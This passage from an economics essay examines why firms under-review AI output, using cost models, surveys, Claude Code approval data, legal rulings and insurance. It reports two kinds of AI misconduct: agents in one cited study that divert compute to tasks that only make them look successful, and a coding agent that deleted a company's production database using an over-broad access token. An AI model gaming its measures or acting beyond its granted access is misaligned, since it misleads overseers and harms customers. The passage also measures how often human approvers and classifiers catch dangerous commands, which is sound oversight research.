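Often the firm pays for only part of the harm. Suppose an escaped error at the invoice firm does $500 of harm, of which the firm bears 40%, or $200, and suppliers and customers bear the rest. At a 4% error rate, the $8 review still prevents an average of $14 of harm per payment, a net gain of $6 for everyone combined. But the firm itself saves only $5.60, so it loses $2.40 on each review and drops it. It would keep reviewing only if it bore more than 8/14 of the harm, or about 57%.

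A manager who cares about suppliers might accept the $2.40 loss. But rivals that don't review can charge $2.40 less, and in a market with thin margins the manager may not be able to keep reviewing. Competition removes this kind of review even though it is worth having.

The gap is likely to be widest for harms that are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI systems that people use to make sexual images of others without their consent. The victims aren't customers of the company that makes the system, so the harm to them doesn't reduce its sales.

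Some harm falls on a firm's competitors. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers with AI and so reduce the spending on which all of them depend. Each firm bears only its own share of the lost demand, and that share shrinks as the number of firms grows, so competition makes excessive automation worse. Competition could likewise reduce review if each AI error made customers distrust every firm in an industry. If the $500 of harm fell equally on all the firms, a monopolist would save the full $14 and keep reviewing. With two firms, each would save only $7 from its own reviews, and both would stop.

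When the firm pays for less of the harm, review may thin out before it disappears. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an agent whose unreviewed errors spread to its later actions. If h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action and β measures how strongly errors spread, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is

(c − h)/(2βh),

as long as h is below c and the result is no more than 1. Suppose β is 1.5 and h is 80% of the review cost. The best policy is then to review about 92% of actions. If the firm pays for only half of the harm, h falls to 40% of the review cost for the firm's purposes, and it reviews only 50%. The formula assumes that reviewers catch everything.

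Forcing every firm to verify more, without other changes, may not make people better off. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* considers AI agents that divert some computing power from useful work to tasks that only make them look successful. More diversion raises the risk of a loss that hits the whole economy, and each firm ignores its own effect on that risk. Owners can pay for verification that makes diversion less attractive. But when all firms verify more, more useful AI work gets done, firms compete harder for workers, and wages rise. Useful work then becomes less profitable, and because the agents partly value profit, they resume some of the diversion. Moving a little money from computing capacity to verification can make people better off if all firms do it together.

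### Reliability that buyers can't see

Review can also fail when customers bear the harm and would pay to avoid it. Suppose the invoice firm's customers bear the full $500. Review lowers their expected loss from $20 per payment to $6. If customers could see this reduction, a firm that reviewed could charge them up to $14 more per payment, which would more than cover the $8 that review costs.

Customers can see the fee and how quickly a payment goes out, but usually not whether anyone checked it. A firm that stops reviewing saves $8, becomes faster, and looks no worse until errors appear. If customers value the speed, a firm that keeps reviewing loses sales, even though customers would want the review.

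Economists call this a market for lemons, after used cars whose defects buyers can't see. Customers can't tell which firms review, so they will pay any firm an extra $14 times the share of firms they think do. Review costs $8, so the extra covers it only if that share is above about 57%. Below that, firms that review lose money and either stop reviewing or leave the market. Customers then expect fewer firms to review, and the share falls further. Even above 57%, any one firm could save $8 by secretly stopping.

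Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested how buyers cope when some AI systems are bad. They gave 330 people 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was fake. People could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten were bad, depending on the group.

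People who had no information about the systems used them too little when most were good and too much when most were bad, and they learned only slowly. Another group saw labels with accuracy scores, but a third of the bad systems also had high scores. When six out of ten systems were bad, choosing one with a high score raised the chance of getting a good system from 40% to 67%. People used the labels well, and the improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems.

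With complete information, people could identify the one good system with certainty, but they still gave it only about 58% of their decisions and earned about 20% less than if they had always used it. Prices were fixed and the sellers were simulated, so the experiment shows how buyers use information about quality, but not whether firms would improve quality in response.

### Warranties, audits and reputation

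A warranty can give a firm a reason to review its output even if customers never see the review. Suppose the invoice firm promises to repay every customer's loss. With review, it spends $8 on checking and an average of $6 on repayments, for a total of $14. Without review, it spends an average of $20 on repayments. Reviewing therefore saves the firm money, and a rival that skips review can't afford to offer the same warranty at the same price. Reviewing also saves money under a partial warranty that pays more than about $286 per error.

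But a customer has to notice the error and show that the firm caused it. A supplier who is paid late has no contract with the firm and gets nothing. The promise also doesn't help if one error costs more than the firm owns. Customers with a full warranty may stop checking their own accounts, so more errors go unnoticed until they are expensive to fix.

An audit gives customers the information directly. Review reduces the share of the firm's payments that contain an error from 4% to 1.2%. If an auditor examines 200 payments thoroughly and passes firms with no more than four errors, a firm that reviews will pass about nine times out of ten, and one that doesn't will pass less than one time in ten. The auditor should choose payments that have already gone out, because otherwise the firm could review carefully only during the audit.

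The sample must grow as AI makes fewer errors. If errors were ten times rarer both with and without review, an auditor would need about 2,000 payments to tell the two firms apart equally well.

Evidence from other markets suggests that audits can work but that firms adapt to them. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which published hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and moved customers toward restaurants with better grades. Report cards for healthcare providers also changed behavior, but led some providers to select patients by risk. A payment firm with a published error rate might similarly turn away complicated invoices. Sellers who can choose what to disclose tend to publish only favorable results, and an AI company can choose which benchmarks to report. Most of this evidence comes from products that are easier to grade than AI.

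Reputation costs the least to set up but works slowly when errors are rare. A customer who sends the firm 20 payments a year has a 44% chance of seeing no errors that year without review and a 79% chance with it, so the customer learns little from one good year. If errors were ten times rarer, the chances would be 92% and 98%, and the customer could hardly tell a firm that reviews from one that doesn't. Customers who share their experiences learn faster. But Erlei and colleagues note that reputation may be too noisy or too easy to manipulate in large, anonymous markets. Reputation also does little for people who were never customers.

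### When review gets cheaper or the AI gets better

How much a firm chooses to review depends on the cost of review and the AI's error rate. Firms review more when review is cheaper. If better software cut the cost of checking a payment from $8 to $4, the firm that bears 40% of the harm would gain $1.60 from each review instead of losing $2.40, and it would start reviewing without any rule. It would keep reviewing as long as it bore at least 29% of the harm. In Tsoy's model, firms likewise buy more safety training when it is cheaper.

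Review prevents less harm when the AI makes fewer errors. At an error rate of 3%, the $8 review prevents $10.50 of harm, so the firm would keep reviewing only if it bore at least 76% of that harm. At 2%, review prevents only $7 of harm, less than it costs, so dropping it is right for everyone. Catalini and colleagues note that verification is less urgent for better-aligned agents because they do less damage when nobody checks them.

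The table compares two review times calculated with the effort formula: the time that is best for everyone and the time that is best for a firm that bears 40% of the harm. In the last column, the firm also has a tool that lets its reviewer find errors twice as fast. The figures in brackets are the percentages of payments that go out with an error.

| Error rate before review | Best for everyone | Best for the firm | Best for the firm, with the tool |
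|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8.3 minutes (2%) | 2.8 minutes (5%) | 3.5 minutes (2.5%) |
| 4% | 4.2 minutes (2%) | None (4%) | 1.4 minutes (2.5%) |
| 3% | 2.4 minutes (2%) | None (3%) | 0.5 minutes (2.5%) |
| 2% | None (2%) | None (2%) | None (2%) |

Without the tool, the firm stops reviewing once the AI's error rate falls to 5%, although review would benefit people as a whole until the rate fell to 2%. Between those rates, a better AI makes the firm's output safer, but not as safe as it should be. For example, when the AI's error rate falls from 8% to 4%, the firm stops reviewing, and the share of supplier payments with errors falls from 5% to 4%. With the tool, the firm also reviews at error rates of 4% and 3%, even though the same people still pay for the harm.

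A fall in the time firms spend on review is therefore hard to interpret. It could mean that competition is forcing them to skimp on review, that the AI makes fewer mistakes, or that reviewers have better tools. For a firm that bore all the harm, the same tool would cut the best review time at an 8% error rate from 8.3 minutes to 6.2 and halve the errors that got through. The share of outputs that still contain an error after review, and who bears the harm from those errors, are better evidence of whether a firm reviews enough than the time it spends.

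## What have firms chosen, and how much of it was voluntary?

Few firms have a legal duty to check every change that an AI agent makes to their software, so whether they do is mostly their own choice. In a survey in the summer of 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat asked its readers whether their organizations let agents make changes to production, the live systems that customers use, if the changes pass automated tests but no person has checked them.

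Among respondents whose organizations deploy autonomous agents, the share whose organizations already allowed some unreviewed changes or were preparing to within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026). The share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future doubled.

| Survey | Respondents | Allow or plan unreviewed changes | Expect to keep human review |
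|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 108 | 75% of those with autonomous agents | 20% |
| August 2026 | 140 | 56% of those with autonomous agents | 42% |

Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the July survey, gives the sample size. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) gives a June figure of 66% of 157 organizations, but this seems to include organizations without autonomous agents. The August figure is 47% when those organizations are included.

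The July and August percentages have the same base, but different people answered, and both groups were self-selected. If they had been random samples, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 13 points, so a 19-point drop would be unlikely to come from chance alone. More of the August respondents had the final say on buying AI, but within that group the share fell even further, from 88% to 61%. Opinion probably did shift among the people VentureBeat reaches, but we can't tell from the survey how far it shifted among firms in general, or why.

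In August, 32% of these firms with autonomous agents already reviewed selectively, allowing unreviewed changes only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were working toward this, so most weren't choosing between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing.

Spending plans hardly changed. When asked which investment in reliability would grow most over the next year, 31% of respondents chose human review in July and 30% in August. A firm can say in a survey that people will stay in charge of approvals without spending anything, so the spending answers may be a better guide to how much checking these firms will do.

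In the July survey, 49% of respondents had seen an AI agent or feature pass the company's tests and then cause a problem that customers noticed. Those companies were moving faster than others toward removing people from deployment decisions. Under the rule for a single output, they should have moved more slowly, because a failure should raise a firm's estimate of the error rate. Companies that use agents most may have both more failures and more to gain from automation, in which case the failures didn't cause the move away from review.

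Surveys by companies that sell related services differ on how much firms check their AI agents. Millares (2026) reports in *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* that 59.5% of respondents' organizations already run agents autonomously in production. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, found that people verify 69% of agents' decisions. Both can be true, because a firm may let one agent run freely and check everything another does. Harness, which sells tools for releasing software, found that organizations put an average of only 53% of agent-related changes through their standard release process, so some changes may skip the usual checks without anyone deciding that they should.

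### What users do when they can choose

Records of what people do with agents are better evidence than surveys of what they intend. Anthropic has published such records for its coding agent, Claude Code, which until August 2026 asked users by default to approve each action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

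The experienced users still oversaw the agent. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for newer users. Only about a third of all interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17% of interruptions the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users wanted to take the next step themselves. An interruption rate therefore overstates how often people catch errors.

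Anthropic's own staff also intervened less as the agent improved. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Under the effort formula, staff should intervene less when errors become rarer, but these figures don't show that they cut back by the right amount.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If those estimates are right, a firm that wanted people to approve only irreversible actions would pause the agent about once every 125 actions. But an AI model made the classifications from limited context, and it couldn't see whether a person checked the work later.

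In Anthropic's data on single actions, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. If complex work goes wrong more often, firms may be reviewing too little where it matters most. They may instead be checking the finished work, since complex tasks have more steps and approving each one can cost far more. The data don't show whether a firm checks at the end or doesn't check at all.

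Companies publish less about how much time their staff spend checking agents. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 about how they used Claude. According to Interview Query's *Inside Anthropic*, the engineers were most comfortable delegating work that was easy to verify or had low stakes. ZenML's *Building and Operating Claude Code with AI Agents at Scale* describes how they have since gone from reading every permission request closely to often giving the agent a specification and letting it build a whole feature. This means fewer checks, but each one could take longer.

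### Approvals that catch little

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic replaced manual approval with "auto mode" as the default on most Claude Code plans. In auto mode, an AI classifier evaluates each action and blocks those that look harmful. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives as one reason for the change that users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are for safe, routine commands.

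In a test with dangerous commands, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%), according to Hyrax, a software vendor that summarizes Anthropic's data. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These detection rates are far below the 70% assumed for the invoice firm. If a user's time costs $100 an hour and each request takes five seconds, an approval costs 14 cents. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and users catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, approval pays for itself only when a dangerous command would cost the firm more than about $10,000. If users catch only 5%, that threshold rises to about $28,000.

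Manual approval also adds less when the classifier is already running. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands. If people are as likely to catch those as any other dangerous command, adding manual approval would stop about 16 more, and would pay for itself only if a dangerous command cost more than about $90,000. People might do better if they recognize dangers the classifier doesn't. Anthropic sells the product it tested, and the testers may have been less careful than users whose own files were at risk.

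Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must reflect a change of mind rather than an error, but the gap suggests that people exercise judgment when a request contains a real decision.

The change of default also makes it harder to say how much was voluntary. Before August, no law required users to approve each command, but many did because that was the default. Many will now stop because the default has changed. Auto mode remained optional on Anthropic's enterprise plan, so the largest customers still got it only if they chose it.

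### Firms that removed a check

Some firms chose to use auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes its use at Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health, and Anthropic says teams at Adobe also run it as their default. Vorwerck's explanation is that approving every command becomes a bottleneck once agents work for hours or several run at once.

Anthropic reports no harm from the change at these firms, and says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. But it chose which customers to feature, and the teams that adopt auto mode first may already be the most productive. These firms also replaced one human check with an automated one, but their programmers may still review the code before it goes live.

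The study of a software company by He and colleagues is a better test, because the researchers measured results and found no rise in reversed changes as human review declined. Together with the auto mode data, this supports the view that some human review of software adds little once automated checks are in place.

Reports of success can leave out repairs that someone else has to make. *AI enthusiasts are in a race against time* (Majors, 2026) recounts a conference talk about large projects finished in weeks with AI. Managers in the audience took it as proof that their engineers should ship code without reading it. Other people Majors knew at the speaker's company described the same projects as a horror show, and some teams there were still cleaning up months later. This is one secondhand account, but the speaker's team could have honestly reported a gain that left other teams with the cleanup.

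### The Amazon outages

In March 2026, several outages hit Amazon's retail website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four high-severity incidents in a single week. One lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out or seeing prices, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about what part AI played and how the company responded.

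The newspaper's account rests on internal emails and briefing documents. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays its report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that a weekly meeting would introduce new safeguards, including a requirement that senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) adds that the contributing factors listed in a briefing note included new uses of generative AI without fully established safeguards. According to a Fortune article reposted by JBizNews, the newspaper also saw a later version of a document for the meeting from which a reference to AI-assisted changes had disappeared.

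Amazon says the report of a new approval requirement is false. It says none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the underlying cause was that its systems let one engineer's mistake spread too far, and that it has updated its internal guidance. It also points out that the *Financial Times* corrected some of its initial claims.

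The accounts might be partly compatible if managers planned the rule and then dropped it, but neither side has said that happened. This dispute is separate from one in February, when GeekWire reported that Amazon denied its AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at its cloud division.

If the *Financial Times* is right, Amazon brought back human review because of its own losses, without any law requiring it. Having a senior engineer sign off on changes could make sense even if serious errors were very rare. Suppose a sign-off costs $50 of the engineer's time and catches half of the changes that would cause an outage, and an outage costs $5 million. The sign-off would cover its cost if one change in 50,000 would otherwise cause an outage.

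If Amazon is right, the case is evidence of a different weakness, because a person already stood between the AI tool and the website and accepted bad advice. A senior engineer who didn't know the wiki was out of date might have accepted it too. Correcting the wiki and limiting how far one mistake can spread would protect against the same error without relying on anyone to notice it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

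On April 24, 2026, a coding agent from the company Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software serves car rental businesses. No one disputes that the agent caused the damage. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published under the name lifeof_jer, that a single command to the hosting company Railway took nine seconds to delete both the database and the backups stored with it.

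The agent had been working on a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the system. According to the AI Incident Database entry, the agent used an access token with much broader powers than the task needed. Railway later helped recover the data and improved its safeguards. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that the disruption lasted 30 hours.

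Live monitoring could hardly have prevented this, because a person would have had only nine seconds to understand the command and stop it. Requiring approval before the command ran might have prevented it, but the tests of dangerous commands suggest that a user who had already clicked through dozens of harmless requests would have had little chance of catching it.

A token that couldn't delete production data would have stopped the command even if no one was paying attention. The firm also pays to restrict a token only once, whereas it pays for review each time. After a serious incident, a firm may therefore restrict what its agents can do and leave the amount of review unchanged. It is still responding to its losses, as the theory predicts, even though it doesn't spend more on reviewers.

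PocketOS didn't bear all the harm. Its customers, car rental companies, lost access to their own records, and people renting cars from them may have been left waiting. Whether PocketOS had to pay for any of that depends on its contracts and the law.

### Court rulings that raise the loss

A legal rule that makes a firm pay for errors can affect checking very differently from one that requires the firm to have a reviewer. At an error rate of 4%, the invoice firm reviews nothing if it bears 40% of the harm, but would review each payment for 4.2 minutes if a court made it pay for all the harm. If a law instead requires a person to approve each payment but leaves the firm's losses unchanged, the firm does best with the shortest approval that satisfies the law.

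*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, raises the loss a firm can expect when its chatbot makes a mistake. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. It rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements.

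The chatbot's answer included a link to the correct policy, but the tribunal held that customers don't have to check one part of a company's website against another. A firm in Air Canada's position therefore can't count on leaving review to its customers.

The decision doesn't require anyone to review chatbot answers, and the sum is too small to make review worthwhile in most cases. If checking an answer costs 50 cents and catches 70% of errors, and each error costs $650, review breaks even when about one answer in 900 is wrong. But most people who receive bad advice never go to a tribunal. If one in ten did, the average loss would be $65, and review would break even only when about one answer in 90 was wrong. An airline may find it cheaper to have the chatbot quote the policy word for word or refuse questions about refunds.

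In the same month, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, similarly held a business information website responsible for a false notice that a company was about to be struck from the commercial register. Software had produced the notice without human involvement, but the court didn't accept that as an excuse. Neither ruling binds courts in other countries, and the Canadian tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts even in Canada. Still, the two rulings give firms less reason to expect that they can avoid responsibility for an AI system's mistakes.

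### Insurers' exclusions and conditions

Insurance can weaken the incentive to review that liability creates. Suppose 1% of AI outputs contain an error, each error costs the firm $5,000, and an $8 review catches 70% of errors. Without insurance, the review saves the firm $35 per output on average. If an insurer pays everything above the first $500 of each error, the review saves the firm only $3.50, so the firm drops it.

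Some insurers have begun to exclude losses from AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. An exclusion makes the firm bear the loss itself, so review becomes more attractive, though still not required. The exclusion also leaves the victim worse off if the firm can't pay.

Insurers can also make cover depend on the firm taking certain precautions. If a fraudster tricks a firm into sending money, for example, some crime policies pay only if staff first confirmed the new bank details by phone. An insurer could similarly cover AI-prepared payments only if a person approved them.

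Under such a condition, a firm can gain much more from approval than from checking. In the example above, approving a payment without reading it would restore the firm's cover and reduce its expected loss from $50 to $5. A careful check would save another $3.50 but cost $8, so the firm would have reviewers approve every payment and examine almost none. To prevent that, the insurer would need to refuse claims when the reviewer had been careless, which is hard to prove, or base its price on how many errors get through.

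Some insurance does depend on results. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through the Lloyd's market in London that pays out when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The insurer then needs to know how often the system fails, and a firm whose reviewers catch errors could in principle pay lower premiums than one whose reviewers don't. That would give firms a reason to improve their review as well as to have it.

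### What the EU's oversight duty requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. It requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

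This duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Before those dates, firms may prepare for oversight because of Article 14, but it does not require them to keep a reviewer.

Even when it applies, Article 14 won't generally require a person to check each output. A bank could meet it with staff who monitor a credit system and step in when something looks wrong. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, where at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this rule in policing and border control.

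Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. The fines raise the cost of having no oversight but don't change the cost of an individual error. A bank that has appointed trained overseers and documented their powers may satisfy a regulator even if the overseers catch very few errors. The Act mentions "effective" oversight, so regulators could demand evidence of detection rates, but it sets no minimum rate.

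Other laws do require a person for every decision of a certain kind. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, though insurers may use AI to help with the decision. The rule doesn't change how much an insurer loses when it wrongly refuses care.

### Do required reviewers check?

An older case from American health insurance shows how little a required review can involve. Many states already expected doctors to examine claims before an insurer rejected them on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna used software to find claims whose treatments didn't match an approved list of diagnoses, and that its doctors then signed the rejections in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed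 the report and called the process a routine way to speed up payments.

At that pace, 300,000 reviews take about 100 hours of doctors' time. In 1.2 seconds, a reviewer who takes six minutes on average to find an error, as the invoice firm's did, would catch about one error in 300. The doctors' signatures may have satisfied a rule, but they could hardly have protected many patients. The insurer also had little financial reason to review claims more carefully, since wrongly rejecting a claim saves it money unless the patient appeals.

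Courts can disregard human review when the reviewer has no real influence. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they seriously affect someone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score counts as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A lender can't necessarily avoid the restriction by having an employee make the formal decision afterward. The ruling encourages firms to give reviewers discretion, though a reviewer with discretion can still make the result worse.

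The AI Act relies heavily on competence and training to make reviewers effective. But the physicians in the Pakistani trial had both, and wrong advice from the AI still made them much less accurate.
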